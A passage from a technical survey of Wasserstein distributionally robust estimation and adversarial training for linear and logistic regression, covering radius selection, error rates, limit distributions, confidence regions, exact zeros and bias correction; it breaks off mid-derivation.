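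The order was the same with 600 features, but those errors are hard to interpret. The profile method's test error with 10,000 samples was 94.9, well below the 100 that no model can beat on average. The two columns for the error in the coefficients also appear to be swapped, since the Euclidean errors are larger than the sums of absolute errors.

On the diabetes data, with interactions between the ten measurements added as features, Blanchet and colleagues trained on 142 patients and tested on the other 300. The average error over 100 random splits was 0.60 for the profile method, 0.57 for cross-validation and 1.38 for least squares, on a scale where predicting the mean gives about 1. The profile method must have used a radius well below the 0.776 given by the printed formula, because a feature strong enough to keep a nonzero coefficient at that radius would have predicted better on its own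 than any of the three methods did.

The profile method therefore gives up some accuracy in small samples. In return, it needs one fit instead of many.

### Why the noise level cancels

The pivotal property follows from comparing the robust loss at the estimate $\hat\beta$ with the robust loss at $\beta^*$, and it does not depend on the profile function. Stefansson and colleagues make this comparison for every order from 2 to infinity.

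The estimate minimizes the robust loss, so its robust loss is at most that of $\beta^*$. The robust loss of $\hat\beta$ is also at least its ordinary mean squared error. Let $e$ now be the vector of all noise terms, and let $\|e\|_q/n^{1/q}$ be their average size, which is the mean absolute value for adversarial training and the root mean square for the square-root Lasso. Inserting the upper bound on the robust loss from the section on linear regression and cancelling $\|e\|_2^2/n$ on both sides gives

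$$\frac1n\|X(\hat\beta-\beta^*)\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac2n\,e^\top X(\hat\beta-\beta^*)+2\delta\,\frac{\|e\|_q}{n^{1/q}}\,\|\beta^*\|_*+\delta^2\|\beta^*\|_*^2.$$

The left side is the in-sample prediction error, the mean squared difference between the fitted and the true predictions at the training inputs. The first term on the right is the danger, because it grows if $\hat\beta$ fits the noise. It is at most $\frac2n\|X^\top e\|\,\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_*$. To control it, Stefansson and colleagues require

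$$\delta\;>\;2\,\frac{\|X^\top e\|/n}{\|e\|_q/n^{1/q}}.$$

If the norm is the maximum norm, the numerator is the largest chance association between the features and the noise. The denominator is the average size of the noise. Doubling the noise doubles both, so the noise level cancels, as it does in the gradient of the square-root Lasso.

For normal noise and features whose absolute values are at most $M$, the condition holds with probability at least $1-4\gamma$ if

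$$\delta=K M\sqrt{\frac{\log(d/\gamma)}{n}}$$

and $K$ exceeds $2\sqrt\pi\approx3.54$. Everything in this formula is known before the experiment, except that the user has to choose the error probability $\gamma$.

The theory determines the rate much better than the constant. Suppose that there are 10,000 samples and 600 features with values $+1$ and $-1$, and that each rule should hold with 95% probability under normal noise. The proposed radii are:

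| Rule | Method | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original square-root Lasso rule | order 2 | 0.039 |
| Profile bound, with the root | order 2 | 0.065 |
| Condition of Stefansson and colleagues | order 2 | 0.079 |
| Condition of Stefansson and colleagues | adversarial training | 0.099 |
| Explicit formula with $K=3.55$ | all orders from 2 | 0.117 |
| Condition of Ribeiro and colleagues | adversarial training | 0.148 |

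All six radii are independent of the noise level and shrink at the same rate as the sample size grows, but the largest is almost four times the smallest. With 350 samples, they would all be 5.3 times as large, and several would exceed any realistic correlation between a feature and the output when the noise is large.

One way to avoid loose constants is to simulate the ratio. The true noise is unknown, but its scale cancels, so artificial normal noise of any size can replace it. Ribeiro and colleagues drew a random normal vector $\xi$ and set the adversarial radius in proportion to $\|X^\top\xi\|_\infty/\|\xi\|_1$. On the wheat data, adversarial training with this radius predicted about as well as the Lasso with a penalty chosen by five-fold cross-validation. The procedure is close to simulating the profile bound, although its justification is based on prediction error rather than coverage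 of $\beta^*$.

### How fast the prediction error falls

Under the condition on $\delta$, Stefansson and colleagues first show that $\|\hat\beta\|_*$ is at most about three times $\|\beta^*\|_*$ when $\delta$ is small. The prediction error then satisfies

$$\frac1n\|X(\hat\beta-\beta^*)\|_2^2\;\le\;6\delta\,\frac{\|e\|_q}{n^{1/q}}\,\|\beta^*\|_*+2\delta^2\|\beta^*\|_*^2.$$

With the pivotal radius, the right side is of order $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, or $n^{-1/2}$ for fixed $d$. Ribeiro and colleagues had proved a similar bound, with larger constants, for adversarial training under the maximum norm. Although the choice of radius doesn't depend on the noise level, the bound still does, because noisier data allow less accurate predictions.

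This rate holds without any assumption about how the features relate to one another, even if some are copies of others. The bound also explains why a pivotal radius eventually lies above the interpolation threshold. A model that fits noisy outputs perfectly has a prediction error of about $\sigma^2$ at the training inputs, however large $n$ is, but the bound goes to zero.

A faster rate of order $1/n$ is possible if the data can tell the relevant features apart. The usual requirement is the restricted eigenvalue condition. Let $S$ be any set of at most $s$ features, and consider all vectors $v$ whose absolute entries outside $S$ add up to at most three times those inside. The condition says that for some constant $\kappa>0$,

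$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\|Xv\|_2\;\ge\;\kappa\,\|v\|_2$$

for every such $v$. Two identical features violate it, because $v=(1,-1)$ changes the coefficients without changing any prediction.

If $\beta^*$ has $s$ nonzero coefficients, the condition holds with the same $\kappa$ for all $n$, and moves are measured in the maximum norm, then the prediction error is at most a constant times $\delta^2$. With the pivotal radius, this bound becomes a constant times $(\log d)/n$. The constant grows with $s^2/\kappa^2$, so the bound is useful only for sparse models whose features are not too strongly correlated. Belloni and colleagues proved a fast rate for the square-root Lasso, and Xie and Huo proved one for adversarial training in a 2024 paper on high-dimensional regression. Stefansson and colleagues extend the fast rate to the orders between these two cases.

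The one-feature example has the fast rate. Shrinkage moves the coefficient by about $0.8\,\delta$, which adds about $0.64\,\delta^2$ to the prediction error. This increase is of order $1/n$ if $\delta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, but if $\delta$ stays at 0.1, the error stays near 0.007 no matter how much data there is.

Stefansson and colleagues checked both rates in simulations with orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity. The error fell like $1/n$ with ten independent features, five of them relevant, and like $1/\sqrt n$ with two features correlated strongly enough to violate the restricted eigenvalue condition. The order made little difference in either case. They consider it an open question whether the order matters in some problems, since errors can differ even when their upper bounds are similar.

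### As many features as samples

The results so far assume that $d$ is fixed or that $\log d$ is small compared with $n$, and for large $d$ they rely on sparse or at least small coefficients. Aolaritei and colleagues study the case where $d$ and $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio and every coefficient may matter. The error in the coefficients then converges to a nonzero limit that depends on the radius, and the best radius minimizes this limit.

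A case with $d=n$ can be worked out directly. Let the features be independent normal variables with variance $1/d$, let the coefficients have a mean square of 1, and let the noise have variance 1. At order 2 with the Euclidean norm, setting the gradient to zero shows that the robust estimate is a ridge regression estimate whose penalty weight depends on the residuals. Standard formulas for random matrices then give the limit of $\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_2^2/d$:

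| $\sqrt n\,\delta$ | Mean squared error per coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.41 |
| 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1.22 or more | 1.00 |

At a radius of zero, the error grows without limit. At $1.22/\sqrt n$, all the estimated coefficients become zero, so the error is the mean square of the true coefficients. The best radius is $0.79/\sqrt n$. Halving it gives a larger error than not fitting a model at all, and doubling it is no better than not fitting one.

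Conservative constants therefore make the radius too large here. The upper bound on the profile function gives a radius of $1.66/\sqrt n$, which sets every coefficient to zero. The exact limit law would give $0.71/\sqrt n$ and an error close to the best possible. Its proof covers only fixed $d$, so this agreement is encouraging but not guaranteed. Using the law also requires knowing the signal-to-noise ratio.

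The best radius in this setting still depends on the noise level, but much less than the best ridge penalty does. If the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.5 to 2, the best ridge penalty becomes 16 times as large, while the best value of $\sqrt n\,\delta$ rises only from 0.62 to 0.91.

Aolaritei and colleagues obtain such error limits for other convex losses, for which no ridge formula exists. Their main tool is the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which replaces a problem containing a random matrix with a simpler one containing two random vectors. In the limit, this becomes a minimax problem in at most four scalar variables, regardless of the size of the data set. Solving it for many radii takes far less computation than simulating the estimator for each one.

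The radius in this analysis is again proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, the result holds for convex losses that grow at most linearly. For order 2, the loss must be smooth and the radius must stay below a bound that decreases as $d/n$ increases. Fixing the penalty on transport instead of the radius, as Sinha and colleagues do for neural networks, simplifies the proof and gives a problem with three scalar variables.

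All these limits assume independent normal features with equal variances, although Aolaritei and colleagues report simulations in which other feature distributions give matching errors. The formulas also depend on the noise distribution and the mean square of the true coefficients, so tuning a radius with them requires knowing these quantities or estimating them from the same data.

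## Limit distributions and confidence regions for the coefficients

A radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ moves the estimated coefficients by about as much as sampling error does. The robust estimate then usually has an approximately normal distribution centred away from the true value. Under the maximum norm the distribution is not normal, because some estimates are exactly zero with positive probability.

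### The joint limit

Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, jointly study the unpenalized estimate $\hat\beta$ from empirical risk minimization, the DRO estimate $\hat\beta_\delta$ of order 2, and the set $\Lambda_\delta$ of plausible coefficients. A coefficient vector $\beta$ belongs to $\Lambda_\delta$ if it minimizes the expected loss under some distribution in the ball, or equivalently if the profile function at $\beta$ is at most $\delta^2$.

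The number of features stays fixed as $n$ grows, the loss is convex in $\beta$ and smooth, and $\beta^*$ is the only minimizer of the population's expected loss. Let $C$ be the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of that expected loss at $\beta^*$, and let $G$ be a normal vector with mean zero and the covariance matrix of the gradient $\nabla_\beta\ell(\beta^*;x,y)$. Let $S(\beta)$ be the root mean square of $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*$ in the population, which is the gradient-norm penalty for order 2. If $\delta=\eta/\sqrt n$, then jointly

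$$\sqrt n(\hat\beta-\beta^*)\Rightarrow C^{-1}G,$$
$$\sqrt n(\hat\beta_\delta-\beta^*)\Rightarrow C^{-1}\big(G-\eta\nabla S(\beta^*)\big),$$
$$\sqrt n(\Lambda_\delta-\beta^*)\Rightarrow C^{-1}G+\{u:\varphi^*(Cu)\le\eta^2\}.$$

Blanchet, Murthy and Si write the squared radius as $\eta/n$, so their $\eta$ is the square of the one here.

The first two limits come from minimizing a quadratic function of $u$, obtained by setting $\beta=\beta^*+u/\sqrt n$ and multiplying the change in the objective by $n$. The average training loss contributes $-G^\top u+\frac12u^\top Cu$, which is smallest at $u=C^{-1}G$. The robust loss adds about $\delta S(\beta)$. This contributes the linear term $\eta\nabla S(\beta^*)^\top u$ and moves the minimizer to $C^{-1}(G-\eta\nabla S(\beta^*))$.

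The third limit measures how far the data must move. To make $\beta^*+u/\sqrt n$ optimal, the adversary has to cancel an average gradient of size $(G-Cu)/\sqrt n$. The smallest average squared distance that achieves this is about $\varphi^*(G-Cu)/n$, where

$$\varphi^*(z)=\sup_\xi\{\xi^\top z-\varphi(\xi)\},\qquad \varphi(\xi)=\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla_x\big(\xi^\top\nabla_\beta\ell(\beta^*;x,y)\big)\big\|_*^2.$$

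The same random vector $G$ appears in all three limits. The difference between the two estimates is therefore not random to first order:

$$\hat\beta_\delta\approx\hat\beta-\delta\,C^{-1}\nabla S(\beta^*).$$

The DRO estimate is the unpenalized estimate shifted towards coefficients that make the loss less sensitive to the inputs. Adding $\delta$ times the root mean square gradient norm to the training loss would give the same estimate to this accuracy. The robust loss is convex, but this penalized objective may not be.

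In the earlier example with a single standard normal feature and $\beta^*=\sigma=1$, taking half the squared error as the loss gives $C=1$, $\nabla S(\beta^*)=\sigma$ and $\varphi^*(z)=z^2/(\sigma^2+\beta^{*2})$. With 400 samples and the 95% radius of $1.39/\sqrt n$, the plausible set is $\hat\beta\pm0.098$, which is the ordinary 95% confidence interval. The DRO estimate is 0.069 below $\hat\beta$, inside that interval. An interval of the same width centred on the DRO estimate would cover the true coefficient only 72% of the time.

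The swap of minimum and supremum mentioned earlier is valid for all convex, non-negative losses, so the plausible set always contains a DRO estimate, provided the set includes limits from slightly larger radii. Blanchet, Murthy and Si give an example with one data point in which the robust solutions become plausible only at radii above $\delta$.

### Three rates for the radius

Now let the radius be $\delta=\eta n^{-\gamma}$. The linear term in the parabola becomes $\eta n^{1/2-\gamma}\nabla S(\beta^*)^\top u$, so $\gamma$ determines whether it vanishes, persists or dominates. In the one-feature example with $\eta=1$, these are the shifts of the DRO estimate, in standard errors of the unpenalized one:

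| Radius | $n=100$ | $n=10{,}000$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| $n^{-1/2}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $n^{-1/4}$ | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

If $\gamma>1/2$, the DRO estimate has the same limit distribution as the unpenalized one, and the plausible set shrinks onto $\hat\beta$ too fast to serve as a confidence region. If $\gamma<1/2$, the shift is larger than the noise, so the error of the DRO estimate falls only at the rate $n^{-\gamma}$, and $\sqrt n(\Lambda_\delta-\beta^*)$ expands to fill the whole space. Only when $\gamma=1/2$ does the estimate converge at the usual rate with a limit distribution that still depends on the robustness.

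The theorem proves that the $1/\sqrt n$ rate holds when the radii shrink fast and that a different limit arises when they shrink slowly. The paper's introduction reverses the two inequalities. Both versions include the boundary case, so the error does not change the recommended rate.

The slow regime includes radii large enough for the ball to contain the population distribution. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, point out that the estimate then converges slowly because such a radius shrinks slowly.

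### Computing the confidence region

The limit of the plausible set contains $\sqrt n$ times the error exactly when $\varphi^*(G)\le\eta^2$. A 95% confidence region therefore needs $\eta^2$ to be the 95% quantile of $\varphi^*(G)$. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the unpenalized estimate $\hat\beta$.
2. Estimate $C$ by the average Hessian of the loss at $\hat\beta$, and the covariance matrix of $G$ by the sample covariance of the gradients there.
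3. Estimate $\varphi$ by replacing its expectation with an average over the samples and $\beta^*$ with $\hat\beta$, and call the result $\hat\varphi$.
4. Draw many normal vectors $G$ with the estimated covariance, compute $\hat\varphi^*(G)$ for each, and take the 95% quantile as $\eta^2$.
5. Report the region of all $\hat\beta+v/\sqrt n$ with $\hat\varphi^*(\hat Cv)\le\eta^2$. The matching radius for the DRO estimate is $\eta/\sqrt n$.

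Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen describe $\hat C$ as a sample covariance, but the theorem requires the average. They note that any number of draws that grows with $n$ is valid in the limit, and give $\log n$ as an example. With 10,000 samples, $\log n$ is about nine, which is far too few draws to estimate a 95% quantile, so it is better to use thousands.

When $\varphi^*$ has no closed form, half-spaces can enclose the region instead. For any direction $v$, every $\beta$ in the region satisfies

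$$v^\top(\beta-\hat\beta)\le\frac{2\eta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\hat\varphi(\hat C^{-1}v)}.$$

This needs only $\hat\varphi$, which is an average. Intersecting the half-spaces for many directions gives a region that is slightly too large, so it does not lose coverage. Taking $v$ along each coordinate axis and its opposite gives simultaneous intervals for all the coefficients.

For linear regression with the Euclidean norm, no enclosure is necessary. The function is $\varphi^*(z)=z^\top(\sigma^2I+\|\beta^*\|_2^2\,C)^{-1}z$, where $C$ is now the average of $xx^\top$, and the region is the ellipsoid

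$$n(\beta-\hat\beta)^\top\hat C\big(\hat\sigma^2I+\|\hat\beta\|_2^2\,\hat C\big)^{-1}\hat C(\beta-\hat\beta)\le\eta^2.$$

The worked example in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* gives a different matrix, which does not follow from the paper's formula for $\varphi^*$.

### How the norm shapes the region

Blanchet, Murthy and Si draw the confidence regions for the coefficients of two features with correlation 0.7. The region is a diamond if the adversary measures moves in the maximum norm, an ellipse if it uses the Euclidean norm, and a rectangle if it uses the sum of absolute changes.

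These shapes depend on the correlation as well as the norm. When the coefficients are small compared with the noise, $\varphi^*(Cu)$ is approximately $\|Cu\|^2/\sigma^2$, so the region is the set of $u$ for which $Cu$ lies in a ball of the adversary's norm. For the maximum norm, that ball is a square, and $C^{-1}$ stretches it along one diagonal into a diamond. For the sum of absolute changes, the ball is a diamond, and the same stretch turns it into a rectangle. When the features are uncorrelated, there is no stretch, so the square and the diamond keep their shapes.

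All these regions have the same coverage but not the same size. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation $-0.95$, unit noise, $\beta^*=(0.5,0.5)$ and 100 samples. The data say little about the sum of the coefficients and much about their difference. With the true values in place of estimates, the half-lengths of the two 95% ellipses are:

| Region | Along $(1,1)$ | Along $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
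| Euclidean DRO region | 3.97 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary region from least squares | 1.09 | 0.18 |

The DRO region is slightly narrower than the ordinary one in the well-determined direction and over three times as long in the other, so its area is almost three times as large. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen accept the larger region because the transport cost can reflect which errors matter most to the user. A statistician who wants the smallest region can instead use a Euclidean distance weighted so that the two regions coincide.

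*Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) extends the theory to a setting that uses knowledge transferred from elsewhere. A tuning parameter, called the alignment parameter, determines how the method uses that knowledge, and the shape of the confidence ellipsoid varies continuously with it. The ellipsoid remains asymptotically valid when the parameter is chosen from the data if the choice converges to a single value.

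### Coverage in simulations

Blanchet, Murthy and Si simulated 1,000 data sets of 100 samples for each of six combinations of coefficients and correlation. They recorded how often each region contained the true coefficients and how often it contained the DRO estimate:

| $\beta^*$ | Correlation | $\beta^*$ in DRO region | $\beta^*$ in ordinary region | DRO estimate in ordinary region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
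| $(0.5,0.5)$ | 0.95 | 94.5% | 94.6% | 99.4% |
| $(0.5,0.5)$ | 0 | 94.0% | 93.5% | 97.1% |
| $(0.5,0.5)$ | −0.95 | 94.8% | 94.4% | 75.8% |
| $(1,0)$ | 0.95 | 94.6% | 95.4% | 93.7% |
| $(1,0)$ | 0 | 94.6% | 94.1% | 100% |
| $(1,0)$ | −0.95 | 95.3% | 94.9% | 91.2% |

The DRO region contained the DRO estimate every time, whereas the ordinary region may exclude it. This is the DRO region's advantage, since both regions covered the true coefficients about as often as they should.

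For strongly correlated features, the limit theorem predicts lower probabilities than the simulations show. Since the difference between the two estimates is not random to first order, the probability in the last column tends to 0 or 1 as the sample size grows. Blanchet, Murthy and Si note that the 75.8% tends to 0. The formula gives the same limit for $(1,0)$ with correlation 0.95 or $-0.95$, where the simulated shares were above 90%. The asymptotic formula approximates these cases poorly at 100 samples. For the third row it predicts a shift of 3.9, but $\beta^*$ has a length of only 0.71, and shrinkage stops at zero.

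The theorem assumes that the adversary can move data anywhere. Restricting the data to a region, for example by bounding a measurement, often does not matter, because only a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n$ of the samples reaches the boundary. Requiring the adversary to keep two features equal affects every sample and changes the shift.

### Adversarial training under the maximum norm

The limit distribution for the DRO estimate does not cover the maximum norm, although the one for the plausible set does. Its dual norm $\|\beta\|_1$ has a kink wherever a coefficient is zero, so $S$ may have no gradient at $\beta^*$. Xie and Huo work out how this kink affects adversarial training. Their theorem covers generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, in which the distribution of the output depends on the inputs only through $x^\top\beta$.

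Let $L'$ be the slope of the loss as the prediction $x^\top\beta$ changes, and let $r=\mathbb{E}|L'|$ at $\beta^*$. Let $K$ be the gradient of $\mathbb{E}|L'|$ with respect to $\beta$ at the same point. For a radius $\delta=\eta/\sqrt n$, the scaled error $\sqrt n(\hat\beta_\delta-\beta^*)$ converges in distribution to the minimizer of

$$V(u)=\big(\eta\|\beta^*\|_1K-G\big)^\top u+\tfrac12u^\top Cu+\eta r\Big(\sum_{\beta^*_j\ne0}\operatorname{sign}(\beta^*_j)\,u_j+\sum_{\beta^*_j=0}|u_j|\Big).$$

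The parabola is the same as before. The other terms come from applying the product rule to the penalty $\delta\|\beta\|_1\mathbb{E}|L'|$. Each nonzero coefficient adds a linear term that pulls its estimate towards zero, while each zero coefficient adds an absolute value term that can hold its estimate at zero.

The theorem requires a convex, twice differentiable loss, an invertible $C$ and at least one nonzero coefficient. Linear and logistic regression qualify under mild moment conditions if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

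Xie and Huo state their radius as a distance, so their $\eta/\sqrt n$ corresponds to a squared radius of $\eta^2/n$ in the notation of Blanchet, Murthy and Si. The two papers therefore agree on the critical rate. If the radius shrinks faster than this, adversarial training has the same limit as empirical risk minimization, and if it shrinks more slowly, the scaled error of adversarial training converges to a nonrandom vector.

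### The probability of an exact zero

Suppose the features are independent standard normal variables and the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. With half the squared error as the loss, $C$ is the identity matrix, $K=0$ and $r=\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80\,\sigma$. The problem then splits into one problem per coefficient. If the true coefficient is zero, the limit minimizes

$$-G_ju_j+\tfrac12u_j^2+\eta r|u_j|,$$

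and the minimum is at zero exactly when $|G_j|\le\eta r$. Since $G_j$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level cancels. The probability is $2\Phi(\eta\sqrt{2/\pi})-1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $\eta=1$ it is 0.575.

This figure holds for any amount of normal noise, but it changes with the shape of the noise distribution. It is 0.52 for double-exponential noise and 0.61 for uniform noise. For the square-root Lasso, the same argument has $\sigma$ in place of $r$, which gives 0.68 for any shape.

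The formula is similar for logistic regression with independent standard normal features. Let $h$ be the average of $\pi_x(1-\pi_x)$, where $\pi_x$ is the true probability of the label $+1$. Then $G_j$ has variance $h$, $r=2h$, and the probability of an exact zero is $2\Phi(2\eta\sqrt h)-1$. Since $h$ is at most $1/4$, this probability is at most about 0.68 for $\eta=1$. It falls as the labels become easier to predict, because $h$ gets smaller.

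Correlation between features makes the estimation errors asymmetric. Suppose there are two features with correlation 0.7, and the first has a positive coefficient while the second has a coefficient of zero. For $\eta=1$ in linear regression, the estimate of the second coefficient is zero with probability 0.60, positive with probability 0.37 and negative with probability 0.03. It is positive more often than negative because shrinking the first coefficient leaves some of the first feature's effect unexplained, and the fit attributes this to the correlated second feature.

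### What the bias does to ordinary intervals

For a nonzero coefficient in the example with independent features, the limit is $G_j-\eta r\operatorname{sign}(\beta_j^*)$. With unit noise, $\eta=1$ and 400 samples, the radius is 0.05, the estimate is biased towards zero by about 0.04, and its standard error is 0.05. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, then covers the true coefficient about 87% of the time. More data does not improve this coverage, because the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate.

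| $\eta$ | Zero coefficient estimated as zero | Bias of a nonzero coefficient, in standard errors | Coverage of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.40 | 93% |
| 1 | 58% | 0.80 | 87% |
| 2 | 89% | 1.60 | 64% |
| 3 | 98% | 2.39 | 33% |

When the true coefficient is zero, the same interval covers it too often, 99.4% of the time at $\eta=1$. Average coverage over all coefficients can therefore look acceptable even when the intervals for the nonzero coefficients cover too rarely.

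Radii chosen for accurate prediction with many features make this much worse. The original rule for the square-root Lasso gave a radius of 0.039 for 10,000 samples and 600 features, which corresponds to $\eta=3.9$. If the features are independent, the estimate of each nonzero coefficient has a bias of 3.9 standard errors, and an ordinary 95% interval contains the true value less than 3% of the time.

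The limits also treat every nonzero coefficient as large, which is misleading for coefficients near zero. With 400 samples, unit noise and $\eta=1$, a true coefficient of 0.05 is one standard error from zero. Adversarial training sets it to zero about 38% of the time, although by the theorem this probability vanishes as $n$ grows.

A larger model has more coefficients that could be wrongly classified as zero or nonzero. With seven irrelevant independent features and $\eta=1$, the probability of setting all seven coefficients to zero is $0.575^7$, or about 2%. Xie and Huo prove that at this rate the probability of identifying the right features stays below 1 no matter how much data is collected.

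Slower rates can also produce exact zeros. They conclude that no other rate can, because the limit at slower rates is not random, but a nonrandom limit can be zero, as it is in this example. If $\delta=n^{-1/3}$, the condition for an exact zero becomes $|G_j|\le n^{1/6}r$, whose probability goes to 1. A slow rate can therefore select the right features, although strong correlations between relevant and irrelevant features can prevent this. It also makes ordinary confidence intervals useless, because the bias of the nonzero coefficients is much larger than their standard error.

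Xie and Huo's simulations give mixed evidence on estimation error at the three rates. They fitted models with ten independent normal features and measured the Euclidean distance between the estimated and the true coefficients:

| Model | $\delta=n^{-1/3}$ | $\delta=n^{-1/2}$ | $\delta=n^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 8 zero coefficients, $n=10{,}000$ | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.082 |
| Linear, 7 zero coefficients, $n=1{,}000$ | 0.242 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

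The logistic result fits the theory, since exact zeros remove much of the noise from the eight irrelevant coefficients. In the linear model the smallest radius did best, and one likely reason is that the noise was weak. At $\delta=n^{-1/2}$ the attack can shift a prediction by $\delta\|\beta^*\|_1\approx0.07$, close to the noise standard deviation of 0.1, so the $\delta^2$ term missing from the limit adds noticeably to the shrinkage. The linear errors are also hard to reconcile with the stated noise, because least squares should have an error of about 0.01.

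### Why other norms give no exact zeros

For attacks in the Euclidean norm, the penalty contains $\|\beta\|_2$, whose gradient is $\beta/\|\beta\|_2$. At $\beta^*=(1,0)$ the gradient is $(1,0)$, so the penalty shrinks the first coefficient towards zero but has no first-order effect on the second. With independent features, the second coefficient has the same normal limit distribution as under least squares, which gives zero probability to the value zero.

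Xie and Huo extend this to every norm $(\sum_j|\Delta_j|^s)^{1/s}$ with $s$ strictly between 1 and infinity. The dual norm is then smooth everywhere except the origin, so it adds only a linear term to the parabola. The minimizer is still normally distributed, but with a different centre. Because the dual norm is not smooth at the origin, a large enough Euclidean radius can set all coefficients to zero together, but it never sets only the irrelevant ones to zero.

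### Why the bootstrap can fail at zero

The bootstrap approximates the distribution of an estimate by drawing new samples from the data and refitting the model. It treats the observed data as the population, so the unpenalized estimate $\hat\beta$ takes the place of the true coefficients. When a true coefficient is zero, $\hat\beta_j$ is almost always nonzero, with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. This is the same order as the threshold below which adversarial training returns an exact zero.

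In the example with 400 samples, unit noise and $\eta=1$, the threshold is about 0.04. If $\hat\beta_j$ is 0.01, about 57% of the bootstrap fits set the coefficient to zero, close to the correct 57.5% for a true coefficient of zero. If $\hat\beta_j$ is 0.075, which is 1.5 standard errors from zero, only 23% do. Both values of $\hat\beta_j$ are quite likely when the true coefficient is zero, so the bootstrap distribution depends on which sample was drawn. A larger sample does not fix this, because the error in $\hat\beta_j$ and the threshold shrink at the same rate.

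As Xie and Huo note, the limit has the same form as the Lasso's, with an absolute value for each zero coefficient. These absolute values are also why the ordinary bootstrap fails for the Lasso. For nonzero coefficients, the bootstrap works only if the bootstrap fits are centred at $\hat\beta$, because their differences from the original adversarial estimate average to about zero and so don't capture the bias.

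### Inference at a fixed radius

When the radius stays fixed, the estimate $\hat\beta_\delta$ no longer converges to $\beta^*$. Blanchet and colleagues explain in their review of DRO that studies of this case compare the estimate with its limit $\beta_\delta$, which minimizes the population version of the same robust problem.

Adversarial training minimizes an average of one robust loss per sample, so the standard theory for such estimators applies when the population robust loss is smooth at $\beta_\delta$. Let $A$ be the Hessian of the population robust loss at $\beta_\delta$ and $B$ the covariance matrix of the gradient of one sample's robust loss. For large $n$, the covariance matrix of $\hat\beta_\delta$ is approximately

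$$\frac1n\,A^{-1}BA^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call an estimate of this expression a sandwich variance, because $B$ is between two copies of $A^{-1}$. It measures how much $\hat\beta_\delta$ varies around $\beta_\delta$ from sample to sample, but not how far $\beta_\delta$ is from $\beta^*$.

In the one-feature example with $\beta^*=\sigma=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the adversarial training estimate converges to 0.917. With half the adversarial loss as the objective, $A\approx1.07$ and $B\approx1.16$, so the standard error is about $1.01/\sqrt n$, nearly the same as for least squares. With 400 samples, a 95% sandwich interval contains the true coefficient about 62% of the time. With 10,000 samples, a typical interval is $0.917\pm0.020$. These intervals are valid for the coefficient that performs best under attack, but they almost never contain the true coefficient of 1.

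The adversarial squared loss has a kink where the residual is zero, which complicates estimating $A$. Averaging second derivatives over the samples omits the kink's contribution and gives 0.997 instead of 1.07 in this example, making the standard error about 7% too large. One can recover the missing contribution by estimating the density of the residuals near zero.

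## Correcting bias and selecting variables

At a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, robust estimates are biased towards zero, and adversarial training keeps some irrelevant features. To correct the bias, Yiling Xie and Xiaoming Huo add an estimate of it back to the DRO estimate. To remove the irrelevant features, they fit the model without an adversary and then train against an attack that can change a feature more if its coefficient in the first fit was small.

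### Adding the bias back

Xie and Huo (2023), in *Adjusted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimator in Statistical Learning*, start from DRO of order 2 with Euclidean distances, fixed outputs and a radius of $\delta=\eta/\sqrt n$. The estimate $\hat\beta_\delta$ then has a first-order bias of $-\delta C^{-1}\nabla S(\beta^*)$, where $C$ is the Hessian of the expected loss and $S$ the root mean square gradient norm. Both are population quantities, so Xie and Huo compute their sample versions at $\hat\beta_\delta$ and define

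$$\hat\beta_{\text{adj}}=\hat\beta_\delta+\delta\,\hat C^{-1}\nabla\hat S(\hat\beta_\delta).$$

The bias is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the relative error in estimating it goes to zero, so the bias left after the correction is of smaller order than $1/\sqrt n$. The adjusted estimate has a normal limit centred at $\beta^*$ with the same covariance matrix as before, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid again. Xie and Huo also prove that no smooth transformation of $\hat\beta_\delta$ has a smaller asymptotic mean squared error. The proof implicitly requires the transformation to work for every parameter near $\beta^*$, which excludes a constant that happens to equal $\beta^*$.

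For linear regression, with half the squared error as the loss, the formula becomes

$$\hat\beta_{\text{adj}}=\hat\beta_\delta+\delta\,\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat\beta_\delta)\,\hat C^{-1}\frac{\hat\beta_\delta}{\|\hat\beta_\delta\|_2},$$

where $\hat C$ is the average of $x_ix_i^\top$. For logistic regression, let $\pi_i$ be the fitted probability of the label $+1$, let $h_i=\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, and let $\bar h$ be the average of the $h_i$. Then

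$$\hat\beta_{\text{adj}}=\hat\beta_\delta+\delta\sqrt{\bar h}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i\,x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\frac{\hat\beta_\delta}{\|\hat\beta_\delta\|_2}.$$

These formulas require features with finite second moments and no exact linear dependence among them. The robust estimate must also be nonzero, since the zero vector has no direction. Poisson regression, a model for counts, has a similar formula but also needs bounded inputs.

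In linear regression the adjusted estimate is simply least squares. The robust estimate minimizes $\mathrm{RMSE}(\beta)+\delta\|\beta\|_2$, and setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\delta\,\mathrm{RMSE}(\hat\beta_\delta)\frac{\hat\beta_\delta}{\|\hat\beta_\delta\|_2}=\hat C(\hat\beta-\hat\beta_\delta),$$

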